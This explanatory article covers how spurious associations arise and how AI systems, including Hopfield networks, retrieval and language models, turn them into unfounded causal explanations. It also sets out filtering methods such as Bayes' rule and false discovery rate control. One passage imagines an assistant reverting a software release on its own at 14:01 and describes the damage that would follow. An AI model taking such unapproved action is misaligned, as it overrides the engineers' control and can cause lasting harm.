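# Spurious associations in machine inference: how AI systems produce unfounded explanations and how these are filtered

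## What is a spurious association, and how does it become an explanation?

A spurious association is a link between two things that results from chance, a shared cause or the method of data collection, and that does not support the explanation drawn from it. AI systems learn both sound and spurious associations from their data and use them to propose explanations. Suppose a web shop slows down at 14:00 and its engineers ask an AI assistant why. The assistant gives the 13:55 software release as the cause because releases and slowdowns often appear together in its records. This explanation is plausible, but so far it rests only on a match between today's events and a pattern in past records.

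An association is a tendency of two things to occur together, or to resemble each other, more than they would if they were unrelated. A candidate explanation, such as "The 13:55 release slowed the shop," is a hypothesis that a person or system proposes to account for an observation and that nobody has yet accepted or rejected. We can call the part of a system that proposes candidates from learned co-occurrence or similarity an association model, though this is not a standard term.

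An explanation can be true even when the association behind it is spurious. The release may have broken something this afternoon, even if the pattern in the records was no reason to think so. "Spurious" describes the support for a conclusion, and the conclusion needs checking either way.

### Where spurious links come from

Aldrich (1995), in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, credits Karl Pearson and G. Udny Yule with the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians used for the following century. Both men also examined cases in which inferences from correlations go wrong.

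Some associations arise purely by chance. Suppose the shop's marketing team sends a newsletter on a random half of all days, with no effect on the servers. The probability that three slowdowns all fall on newsletter days is one in eight. If the records cover eight such activities, each with its own random half of the days, on average one of them will have happened on all three slowdown days.

Spurious correlations are a worse problem in measurements that cycle over time. Yule (1926), in *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, considered two smooth waves with the same period, one a quarter of a period behind the other. Their correlation is zero over a full cycle, but it can be about −0.92 over one quarter of the cycle and about +0.92 over the next, so anyone who sees only a short stretch may find a strong correlation of either sign. Server load, which rises and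 falls every day, behaves in much the same way.

Other links come from a shared cause. The shop's developers like to release just after lunch, when customers also like to browse, and the extra traffic slows the site. The daily routine causes both the releases and the slowdowns, so the slowdowns would continue even if the developers stopped releasing.

Arithmetic can imitate a shared cause. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*, takes three unrelated quantities and divides the first two by the third. The two ratios now correlate, to a good approximation, by

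ρ = v₃² / √((v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²)),

where each v is the spread of a quantity relative to its average. If the three spreads are equal, ρ is 0.5, although the original quantities have no connection at all. Pearson's name for this was "spurious correlation". A dashboard that plots errors per visitor next to orders per visitor invites exactly this mistake, since both lines jump whenever the visitor count drops.

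The last source is how the data were selected. Suppose the assistant learned from incident reports. Engineers write a report when something breaks and list recent releases in it. A release with no failure after it produces no report, so almost every release in the assistant's records is followed by a failure.

### Peirce's abduction

A link in the data can become an explanation only when something needs explaining. In his *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903, on the manuscript site FromThePage), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce observed that an expected event teaches us nothing new, while a surprising one makes us want an explanation and leads us to form a hypothesis. He called this kind of reasoning abduction.

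*Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* sets out Peirce's form of abduction. The first premise is that someone has observed a surprising fact, C. The second is that if a certain hypothesis, A, were true, C would be "a matter of course". The conclusion is only that there is reason to suspect that A is true. In the shop, C is the slowdown and A is a faulty release. The step from C to A is reasonable but limited, since Peirce held that abduction asserts its conclusion "only problematically or conjecturally".

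He was blunter in *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), also on FromThePage. Abduction "commits us to nothing", he said, and merely puts a hypothesis on the "docket of cases to be tried". He argued that because there are so many hypotheses and verifying them takes so much time and effort, the order of testing should depend heavily on how much each test requires. If one hypothesis takes two or three days to test and another takes a month, the quicker one should be tested first, even if it looks much less likely. By this reasoning, the engineers would look at the traffic graph, which takes a minute, before going through the release line by line, which might take the afternoon.

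Harry Frankfurt noticed a gap in the schema in 1958, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* explains. Hypothesis A already appears in the second premise, so whoever draws the inference must have thought of A beforehand, and the schema cannot be its source. In an AI system, the association model supplies A, for example "faulty release", because releases appear next to slowdowns in the records. A spurious association becomes an explanation when it supplies an A that would, if true, make the slowdown a matter of course. This looks like a respectable reason to suspect A, although nobody has checked whether the association is sound.

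Frankfurt also complained that infinitely many hypotheses may account for a given fact, so the schema selects very little. According to the encyclopedia, however, making a fact "a matter of course" could mean explaining it satisfactorily, which perhaps only a handful of hypotheses can do. But even a handful is too many. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, gives the example of a burning object that goes out in a vacuum. One would expect this if burning consumes oxygen. One would also expect it if burning releases a substance (phlogiston) into the surrounding air, since a vacuum has no air to receive the substance. Abduction in Peirce's sense allows both theories, even though they contradict each other.

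### Inference to the best explanation

Most philosophers now use "abduction" for a stronger kind of inference, which Gilbert Harman described in 1965 and named inference to the best explanation. One infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any rival would. In Dellsén's example, the hypothesis that smoking causes lung cancer explains the higher cancer rate among smokers better than coincidence does, and better than the hypothesis that cancer causes smoking, which the statistician R. A. Fisher seriously proposed. Cause and effect could be reversed in the shop example too, since a developer may have pushed out the 13:55 release because the site was already starting to struggle.

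Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, distinguishes two senses of "best" explanation. The likeliest explanation is the one most probably true, and the loveliest is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. "Opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power" is very likely but not at all lovely. Lipton claims that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. His main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who investigated childbed fever in a hospital where almost all the cases occurred in one of two maternity wards. Overcrowding or bad air might cause fever, but they could not explain the difference between the wards. Medical students came straight from autopsies and examined women only in the first ward, which could explain the difference. When Semmelweis had them disinfect their hands, the fever there declined.

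This case supports the value of explanatory thinking, though the comparison between the wards and the hand-washing trial may have provided much of the evidence. In *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit*, Nyrup (2014) asks why a hypothesis should be more likely to be true just because it would explain a lot if it were, a worry Lipton himself called Voltaire's objection. Drawing on Peirce, Nyrup answers that explanatory merit justifies pursuing a hypothesis, because learning that it is true would be valuable, and that accepting it is a separate matter. Physicists do behave this way. In 1956 T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang proposed that certain particle interactions violate a mirror symmetry known as parity, which would have solved a puzzle about particle decays. Many physicists involved expected the experiments to refute the idea. Nyrup recounts that Richard Feynman bet 50 dollars to 1 against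 it and lost.

Bas van Fraassen raises a further objection, discussed at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), that the best explanation on the list may be "the best of a bad lot". To infer that it is true, one has to assume that the true explanation was on the list, and people rarely have grounds for that. Lipton would also require the best explanation to be good enough in its own right, but there is no settled criterion for "good enough". Theo Kuipers proposed a more modest rule, under which one infers only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than the other candidates.

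Van Fraassen's objection applies to the shop example. If a failing disk is slowing the site and the records contain nothing about disks, the release can be the best explanation on the list without being the cause. On Peirce's reading, the assistant's answer is a reason to inspect the release, while on Harman's it may be a reason to believe the release is at fault, though that belief is only as good as the list of explanations the assistant chose from.

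### One process proposes, another tests

Peirce's division of labour suggests a design in which one process proposes candidates and a separate one tests them. This closely resembles the hypothetico-deductive model in philosophy of science, in which a scientist guesses first, then deduces consequences from the guess and checks them. Dellsén reports that Carl Hempel thought there could be no rules for guessing. The design is attractive because it doesn't need such rules. It can propose candidates carelessly, even wildly so, as long as it tests them carefully.

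*From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) organises its survey of AI hypothesis discovery along these lines, with abduction to generate hypotheses, deduction to derive predictions and induction to compare the predictions with what happens. The hypotheses usually come from a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and that writes by repeatedly making such predictions. Often the model is paired with a retrieval system, a program that searches a store of documents or records for the items that best match a query and supplies them to the model. In the shop, the retrieval system finds old incident reports that resemble today's slowdown, and the language model writes the sentence about the release.

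Splitting a system into stages does not guarantee that it tests its hypotheses against the world. One pipeline that He and Chen describe has five modules. The first generates hypotheses, and the other four check whether a hypothesis is logically consistent, whether it merely copies the given text, whether it generalises and whether it is trivial. These checks are sensible, but none of them, as described, requires a new observation, so an explanation such as "The release slowed the shop" could pass all four without one.

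### Prior, likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

Testing by strict deduction is also too rigid for cases like the shop's. A faulty release does not guarantee a slowdown, and a slowdown does not rule out other causes. But one can still say how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis. Dellsén imagines a new geological theory that gives a 10% probability to an earthquake in your city next week, while every other theory gives it less than 0.00001%. If the earthquake happens, it strongly supports the new theory, even though the theory never implied that it would happen.

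The prior is the probability one gives a hypothesis before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation* uses wet grass as an example. Rain is the obvious explanation in New England, but a sprinkler may be the better one in Arizona at the height of the dry season, because the priors differ. If the street next to the grass is dry, the evidence favours the sprinkler in both places, because rain would have wetted the street too.

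Bayes' rule combines the two, most simply in terms of odds (the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false):

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose releases caused one in five of the shop's past slowdowns. The prior is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The engineers then find that the slowdown is worst on the checkout page, which the release changed. Say they would see this 90% of the time if the release caused the slowdown and 30% of the time otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the posterior odds are 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. The evidence supports the assistant's answer, but the answer is still more likely to be false than true.

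Next they check the servers that have not yet received the release and find them just as slow. Suppose that, given the checkout finding, this result has a probability of 5% if the release is at fault and 50% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1/10, so the odds that the release is at fault fall to 3/40, a probability of about 7%.

The rule also shows what is wrong with the assistant's original reason. If the shop puts out a release every ten minutes around midday, a release will precede any midday slowdown by less than ten minutes, whatever the cause. A release just before the slowdown is therefore certain under both hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it doesn't change the odds.

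Peirce would have been uneasy about the prior. In the lecture on FromThePage, he thought it a grave mistake to attach much importance to how likely a hypothesis looks in advance, since such judgements are "mostly merely subjective". He made an exception for extreme cases with good objective support, such as a man who claims he can turn lead into gold, but even there he thought low likelihood justified only postponing the test. A prior based on a count of past slowdowns is less open to his objection than one based on a hunch, but the count has to include the cases that never made it into an incident report.

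So far, the engineers have spent a few minutes checking the assistant's candidate explanation. A bad candidate does no other harm until somebody accepts it or acts on it. If the assistant had been allowed to undo the release by itself at 14:01, the shop would have lost whatever the release had fixed and stayed slow, and the engineers might well have stopped looking for the real cause.

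## How do associative memories, search and language models produce candidate explanations?

The web shop's assistant blamed the 13:55 release because releases and slowdowns appear together in its records. Very different mechanisms can produce such an answer from such records. The easiest to follow mathematically is the Hopfield network, a small artificial memory. It isn't a practical tool for diagnosing a web shop, but a few lines of algebra are enough to show why it produces memories of things that never happened.

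### The Hopfield network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a memory that retrieves a whole item from part of it. In his example, the input "& Wannier, (1941)" might be enough to retrieve the full reference for a physics paper by H. A. Kramers and G. H. Wannier. An ideal memory could retrieve it even from the misspelling "Vannier, (1941)".

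The network has N units, each with the value +1 or −1. (Hopfield used 1 and 0, but the formulas are shorter with signs.) A pattern assigns a value to every unit. For an incident at the shop, each unit might hold the answer to one yes-or-no question, with +1 for yes. To store P patterns, one sets the weight of the connection between units i and j by Hebb's rule, which goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb:

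wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₖ ξᵢᵏ ξⱼᵏ.

Here ξᵢᵏ is the value of unit i in pattern k, and no unit has a connection to itself. The product is +1 if the two units have the same value in a pattern and −1 if they differ. The weight is therefore the number of patterns in which the two units agree minus the number in which they differ, all divided by N.

To recall something, one sets the units to the cue and then updates them one at a time, in random order:

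Sᵢ ← sgn(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Sⱼ),

where Sᵢ is the current value of unit i and sgn means "the sign of". In effect the other units vote on the value of unit i, and the weights determine how much each vote counts and in which direction.

This process has to stop somewhere. Hopfield showed this with a quantity he could treat like the energy of a physical system,

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ.

If unit i flips, the energy E changes by 2Sᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Sⱼ, where Sᵢ is the value before the flip. A unit flips only when its value and the sum have opposite signs, so every flip lowers the energy. Since the network has a finite number of states, it must eventually reach one where no single flip lowers the energy, and it stays there. If the network stores only a few patterns, each pattern is one of these stable states, and a network that starts from a damaged copy of a pattern usually returns to the original.

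Unfortunately, there are other resting points. Suppose the shop has stored three incidents. For four of the units, the last row of the table gives the majority value in each column.

| | Release in the last hour | Newsletter that morning | Checkout slow | Errors in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Incident 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Incident 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
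| Majority | yes | yes | yes | yes |

No incident had all four features, but each incident matches the majority row in three of the four columns. Long random patterns give about the same proportion. At any position, the majority differs from one of the three patterns only if the other two both differ from that pattern, which has a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼. The majority state therefore agrees with each pattern in about 75% of positions.

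To see that it is also stable, define the overlap mₖ between the network's state and pattern k as the share of units that agree minus the share that disagree. If one substitutes Hebb's rule into the update rule, the input to unit i becomes Σₖ mₖ ξᵢᵏ, apart from a small correction for the missing self-connection. In the majority state the overlap with each of the three patterns is ¾ − ¼ = ½, and the overlap with every other stored pattern is close to zero. The input is therefore approximately

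½ (ξᵢ¹ + ξᵢ² + ξᵢ³).

The bracket equals ±1 or ±3, and its sign is the majority value, which unit i already has. So no unit flips, and the network will hold this state as firmly as a stored pattern. This holds only when P is small compared with N, because otherwise the small overlaps with the other patterns add up and can reverse the sign.

A network that can only move downhill in energy also can't use energy to recognize the mixture as spurious, because it can't compare the minimum it has settled in with a deeper one elsewhere. In terms of the overlaps, E is −(N/2) Σₖ mₖ² plus a constant. Leaving the constant aside, a stored pattern has an energy of −N/2 and the three-pattern mixture has −3N/8, so the mixture's minimum is three quarters as deep.

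Kleinfeld (2022), in *Recurrent neuronal networks*, credits Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky with discovering these mixture states, which they described in 1985. Mixtures of five, seven or any other odd number of patterns can also be stable. Even numbers don't work because the votes may tie. The reverse of every stored pattern, with all the signs switched, is also a resting point. Mixtures that include reversed patterns are resting points too, so each set of three patterns has eight possible mixtures. Ten stored patterns contain 120 sets of three, so they can produce 960 unwanted three-pattern mixtures, almost a hundred for each stored pattern.

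For a long time, most of this rested on simulations and on calculations that were not rigorous proofs. Gayrard (2025), in *Mixed Memories in Hopfield Networks*, proved that a large class of such mixtures is stable, provided the number of stored patterns does not grow too fast with N. Her proof also covers the "dense" and "modern" Hopfield models, which use a steeper energy function and can store far more patterns, so a larger memory does not by itself eliminate the mixtures.

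A network's chance of settling into a false memory depends on its starting state. Hopfield ran simulations with 30 units and 5 stored patterns, starting from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its reverse, 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning", and 5% stopped very close to a stored pattern. He also used altered stored patterns as cues. With up to 5 of the 30 units changed, the network reached the nearest stored pattern more than 90% of the time, but with 12 changed this fell to about 20%. Even a cue that resembles nothing in the memory leads to some stable state, so the network cannot return an empty result.

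A Hopfield network can store only a limited number of patterns. Hopfield estimated from his simulations that recall becomes badly unreliable beyond about 0.15N patterns, where N is the number of units. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky later calculated the limit for large networks, which Kleinfeld gives as 0.138N, or 138 patterns for 1,000 units. Beyond this limit, recall drops abruptly from nearly perfect to useless. The limit is specific to Hebb's rule for setting the weights. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) cites a theoretical upper bound of 2N for better rules.

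Three-pattern mixtures are false memories that occur when a network is lightly loaded. According to Kleinfeld, they are stable only up to about 0.03N stored patterns, or 30 in the network of 1,000 units. At higher loads, the false memories increasingly resemble no particular handful of stored patterns. An engineer could recognise a three-pattern mixture as a jumble of three old incidents, but a false memory of the later kind would look like an unfamiliar incident.

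Researchers on these networks call any stable state that nobody stored "spurious", but such states can still be useful. *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2025) describes "prototype states", which the network never received but which represent what many stored examples have in common. If the shop had forty similar incidents on file, a state that blended them might describe its typical slowdown well. But the same arithmetic that produces prototypes also produces jumbles.

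*The recent Physics and Chemistry Nobel Prizes* compares this behaviour to hallucination in neural networks, meaning fluent output without a basis in fact. The comparison is fair for the results, since both produce a plausible whole out of true parts. But it explains little about language models, which developers train in a completely different way.

### Similarity search

A retrieval system keeps its documents intact, so it cannot blend three incidents into one, but it can return a real document that is irrelevant to the question.

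Most current systems first convert each text into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. A neural network does the conversion, and its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings receive similar vectors. A question goes through the same conversion. The system then scores each document d against the question q, usually by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

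and returns the k documents with the highest scores, where k is some fixed number such as five.

The search returns k documents however poorly they match the query. If the real cause is a failing disk, which the shop's records never mention, the search still returns the five reports that most resemble "checkout slow since 14:00". Four of them may well mention a release, since most of the reports do. To the engineers, or to a language model that reads the results, these four reports look like independent support for the release theory, but their agreement reflects the bias already in the records.

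A minimum similarity score would remove documents on unrelated subjects. It would not help much here, because the reports about releases deal with the same shop, page and symptom as the question. Similarity measures whether two texts are about the same thing, so a report can score highly without containing the answer.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction precise by defining context as sufficient if the retrieved text contains enough information to support a plausible answer to the question. In one of its examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, because no train runs from Texas to France.

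To apply the definition at scale, they had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, label each case. It correctly labelled 93% of 115 difficult cases that people had labelled by hand. They then examined three standard collections of questions. In one of them, Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4% of the cases lacked sufficient context, even though the documents are a fixed part of the collection.

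Joren and colleagues found that adding retrieved text made models answer more questions correctly but abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this decline is desirable, since retrieval makes some questions answerable. But all the models they tested also gave wrong answers in many cases where the text was insufficient and they should have abstained. Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of any context may raise a model's confidence. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, and the three models behaved so differently that a single explanation may not fit. All three date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

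A system that declined to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose correct answers along with wrong ones. The leading models in the study still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Often they had learned the answer in training. In other cases the question allowed only two or three possible answers, or the text supplied one missing link and the model could fill in the rest.

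Under this definition, a text can be sufficient and still be wrong. If an old report states that a release caused the slowdown in March, it is sufficient context for a question about March, even if the engineers who wrote it were mistaken. For a new event, the archive is nearly always insufficient, because no report from last year can contain the cause of a slowdown that began at 14:00 today. Unless the system also retrieves today's measurements, it can at most find earlier cases, and the engineers still need to know whether those cases are a guide to this one.

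### Swanson's ABC rule

While similarity search looks for documents close to the question, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, was interested in documents that are far apart. He reasoned that if some papers connect A with B and others connect B with C, then A may be related to C, even if no paper mentions both. Researchers call this method literature-based discovery, and Swanson called what it finds "undiscovered public knowledge".

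Swanson's best-known case, from 1986, concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which small arteries spasm, typically in the fingers and in response to cold, turning the skin white and then blue. Medical papers reported that people with the syndrome tend to have unusually viscous blood and platelets that clump easily. A separate group of papers reported that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Swanson connected fish oil (A) to Raynaud's (C) through these properties of the blood (B), and proposed that fish oil might help patients with the syndrome.

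Three years later DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a double-blind trial with 32 patients, who took either fish oil or olive oil. Among patients with the primary form of the syndrome, which has no known underlying disease, fish oil lengthened the time before cold brought on an attack. Patients whose Raynaud's accompanied another disease did not improve. This small trial is encouraging evidence for half of the hypothesis, which is more than most computer-generated hypotheses ever receive.

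Swanson's argument also depends on the direction of each link. Fish oil lowers blood viscosity, which is too high in Raynaud's patients. A program that only counts which terms appear together ignores that direction. It would be just as likely to propose a substance that thickens the blood, since that substance also appears next to "viscosity", and a patient who took it might get worse.

Even when the directions of the links are preserved, an association between A and B and another between B and C don't guarantee one between A and C. Suppose the shop's visitors come either from the newsletter or from search engines, and that the two streams vary independently and by equal amounts. Each stream then has a correlation of 1/√2, about 0.71, with total traffic, which is their sum, but the correlation between the two streams is zero. A program that applied the ABC rule would find two strong links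 and wrongly infer that newsletter traffic and search traffic are connected.

The number of chains is also a problem. If A links to 100 terms and each of those links to another 100, there are 10,000 two-step paths from A, and a third step would raise that to a million. Some paths end at the same C, so there may be fewer distinct candidates than paths. But a researcher who can follow up ten ideas a year could check few of the candidates on a list of thousands.

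A search can also start from both A and C, rather than A alone, and look only for the terms that connect them. In Swanson's program, Arrowsmith, the user runs two searches of the medical literature and the program looks for terms that the two sets of articles share. This shortens the list considerably, but a shared term is weaker evidence than it seems, because unrelated topics can share terms by chance. Suppose the literature uses 20,000 terms and each topic has links to 100 of them, chosen at random. Two unrelated topics will then share 100 × 100 / 20,000 = 0.5 terms on average, and the probability that they share at least one is about 39%. Chance overlaps are more common in real literature, because words such as "inflammation" appear almost everywhere.

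A program can rank its candidates, for example by how many separate terms connect A to C, and it can ignore words that are too common to be informative. These measures reduce the number of candidates, but they favour well-studied connections, and the method was meant to find overlooked ones. The fish oil case shows that the ABC rule can lead to a hypothesis worth testing. But it is famous partly because it worked out, and it doesn't show how many equally neat chains lead nowhere. In the shop, the same kind of reasoning could run that the release changed the checkout page, the checkout page depends on a payment company, and the payment company has had outages. Each link is true, but the conclusion that the release led to an outage at another firm is probably nonsense.

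### Next-word prediction

A language model needs no explicit chain and no search to arrive at the release. During training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next token, which may be only part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model to reduce the average of

−log p(the word that actually came next).

This penalty is small when the model gave the actual word a high probability and large when it did not. Suppose that in the training text the phrase "The slowdown was caused by" continues with "a release" in 70 cases out of 100, and that nothing earlier in the text helps to tell the cases apart. If the model gives "a release" the probability p, its average penalty is

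−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequency in the text. When somebody asks about today's slowdown and supplies no distinguishing details, "a release" is still the most probable continuation, whatever happened at 14:00. The model has learned correctly how people write about slowdowns. Whether releases cause 70% of them is another matter, since the incident reports never covered the uneventful releases.

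Predicting from words that often appear together can also confuse one relation with another. Texts about Australia mention Sydney far more often than Canberra, so a system that relied only on co-occurrence would name Sydney as the capital. Modern language models get this right because their training text also contains many sentences about capitals and because they take account of the question's wording, including the word "capital". They are still prone to this confusion where few sentences state the relation in question. For example, the training text may contain a hundred pages that mention an obscure software component alongside a certain error, and none that explains whether the component causes it. The component is then the best available prediction for the cause, and the model will state it as fluently as it names the capital of Australia.

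Developers usually train a model further after this stage, for instance to follow instructions or to solve problems with checkable answers. They can also include relevant data in the question. This raises the question of whether a model still proposes a cause when the data it is given show no connection.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, tested this with a task that psychologists have long used on people. The participant sees a series of cases in which a possible cause is either present or absent, and an outcome either follows or doesn't. In their illustration, 100 patients took a pill and 40 recovered, while another 100 took no pill and 40 of them also recovered. Psychologists call the difference between the two recovery rates the contingency:

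ΔP = P(recovery | pill) − P(recovery | no pill) = 40/100 − 40/100 = 0.

People who look only at the 40 people who took the pill and got better often conclude that it works. Psychologists call this the illusion of causality.

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of a treatment and a condition. Some used invented names, such as "Glimber medicine" for "Drizzlemorn disorder", and others used placeholders, such as "Medicine Y" for "Disease X". The rest paired conditions with alternative therapies such as acupuncture or with established drugs such as paracetamol. From these pairs they generated 1,000 scenarios. Each scenario listed 20 to 100 patients in plain language and had a contingency of zero. For most of the pairs, the instructions cast the model as a hospital doctor with an experimental drug. The model then rated the treatment's effectiveness on a scale from 0 (not effective) through 50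 (quite effective) to 100 (totally effective). On the standard view of the task, the correct answer is always 0.

The table gives the results from ten runs of each scenario.

| Model | Mean rating | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

None of the three models came close to answering zero consistently, and GPT-4o-Mini rated treatments that did nothing as rather better than "quite effective". The results were similar when Carro and colleagues removed most of the randomness from the models' output. Gemini did best, but its ratings varied most, so some of its zeros may be due more to that variation than to understanding the principle.

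The models were already more than a year old when the study appeared, and the researchers did not ask them to reason step by step before answering, which would have given them a chance to count the cases. Carro and colleagues point out that models may avoid the ends of a scale. The only correct answer was at one end, so this habit would look like an illusion of causality. They did not test people on the same material, so the study does not show whether the models did better or worse than a human reader.

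The models' high ratings for established drugs do not seem to come from prior knowledge. Somebody who knows that paracetamol reduces fever has good reason to rate it above zero even after reading about 40 patients for whom it made no difference, because by Bayes' rule a small sample should not wipe out a strong prior. But if prior knowledge explained the ratings, they should have dropped for Glimber medicine, an invented treatment, and they did not. If anything, the models rated the invented and unnamed treatments slightly higher.

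This also counts against the simplest explanation, that models link words that often appear together in training text, since no training text can have mentioned Glimber medicine alongside Drizzlemorn disorder. The model could still be using a broader association. In most writing about medicines, a doctor gives a patient a drug, the patient recovers and the recovery is attributed to the drug, and a model can apply that pattern to unfamiliar names. The experiment is consistent with this explanation, but equally with a tendency to give middling or favourable scores.

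Carro and colleagues take their results as support for the view that language models reproduce causal language without understanding causality. This seems to go further than their design allows, because every scenario had a contingency of zero, so the results can't show whether the ratings respond to the data. If a model gives 40 to a useless medicine, it could still be using the patient list, with its scale off, if it would give 90 to an effective one, but it is ignoring the list if it would give 40 to both. Carro and colleagues propose adding helpful and harmful treatments in future work, which would separate the two cases.

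## Why are so many plausible candidates false?

An association model can propose a hundred causes for a slowdown almost as easily as one. Most of them will be wrong, since a slowdown usually has only one cause or a few. Most of the candidates that pass a good test can be wrong too.

Suppose the shop's assistant produces 1,000 candidate explanations in a year, and 10 of them are true. The engineers put each one through a filter, meaning any step for deciding whether to keep a candidate, test it further or drop it. This filter passes 80% of the true candidates and 5% of the false ones. So 8 true candidates pass, along with about 50 of the 990 false ones, and only about 14% of the candidates that pass are true.

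The 5% is the share of false candidates that survive, so it doesn't imply that 95% of the survivors are true. False candidates outnumber true ones 99 to 1. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds of 1/99 by the likelihood ratio of 80%/5% = 16 gives posterior odds of 16/99, or roughly one to six, that a survivor is true.

A second test can help a great deal or hardly at all:

| | True | False | Share true |
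|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After the first test | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| After a second, independent test | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| After a second test that repeats the first one's errors | 8 | 44.6 | 15% |

The tests are independent if passing the first doesn't make a false candidate more likely to pass the second, and the same holds for true candidates. The last row assumes a second test that passes all 8 true survivors and 90% of the false ones. Over the full 1,000 candidates, this test could have the same rates as the first, 80% and 5%, so the problem could not be detected from its rates alone. A second test can easily repeat the first one's error. For example, if the first test compares times in a server log whose clock is wrong, a second query to the same log will return the same wrong times.

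Each independent test also drops some true candidates. After two tests, the engineers have lost an average of 3.6 of the original 10. These losses are false dismissals, while the false candidates that get through are false acceptances. When true candidates are rare, false acceptances do more than false dismissals to lower the share of true ones among the survivors. If the first test passed every true candidate, that share would rise only from 14% to 17%, but if it passed 1% of the false candidates instead of 5%, the share would rise to 45%.

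The share of survivors that are true also depends on the share of candidates that are true. If 100 of the 1,000 candidates were true, 64% of the survivors of the first test would be true. If the engineers instead asked the assistant for 10,000 candidates, and 15 of those were true, they would find more true explanations than before, 12 on average. But about 500 false ones would also pass the test, so only 2.3% of the survivors would be true.

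### Many tests at once

A statistical test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the candidate has no effect. Researchers often accept candidates with a p-value below 0.05, so they accept about 5% of those with no effect. This percentage is called the type I error rate. If they test 20 candidates with no effect and the tests are independent, the probability of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

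The traditional remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. This keeps the probability of accepting even one false candidate at 5% or less. But with 1,000 tests, a candidate needs a p-value below 0.00005, and many true candidates will fail.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict aim. If R is the number of candidates one accepts and V is the number of false ones among them, the false discovery rate is the expected value of V/R, which counts as zero when R is zero. Their procedure keeps this rate at or below a chosen level q. One sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i for which

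p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/m) × q,

and accepts every candidate up to and including that rank.

Their example is a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. One part tested 15 outcomes. Nine had p-values below 0.05, and the other six had p-values above 0.3. With q = 0.05, the limits for the first nine are as follows.

| Rank | p-value | Limit (rank/15 × 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
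| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0200 |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0233 |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0267 |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0300 |

The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure accepts four differences. Bonferroni applies the first limit to every p-value and accepts only three. It doesn't accept the difference in the death rate in hospital. A doctor who cares mainly about deaths may be uncomfortable that this result depends on the choice of procedure. The false discovery rate describes the list as a whole, so it doesn't give the probability that this particular result is false.

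Estimating the number of false acceptances shows why the limits make sense. With 15 tests, a cut-off of 0.05 lets through at most 0.75 false results on average. Nine results passed, so up to about 8% of them may be false, which is more than 5%. A cut-off of 0.0095 lets through at most 0.14 false results on average, which is under 4% of the four that passed. For the assistant's 1,000 candidates, the same estimate gives 50 false acceptances out of 57, so the procedure would require a much stricter cut-off.

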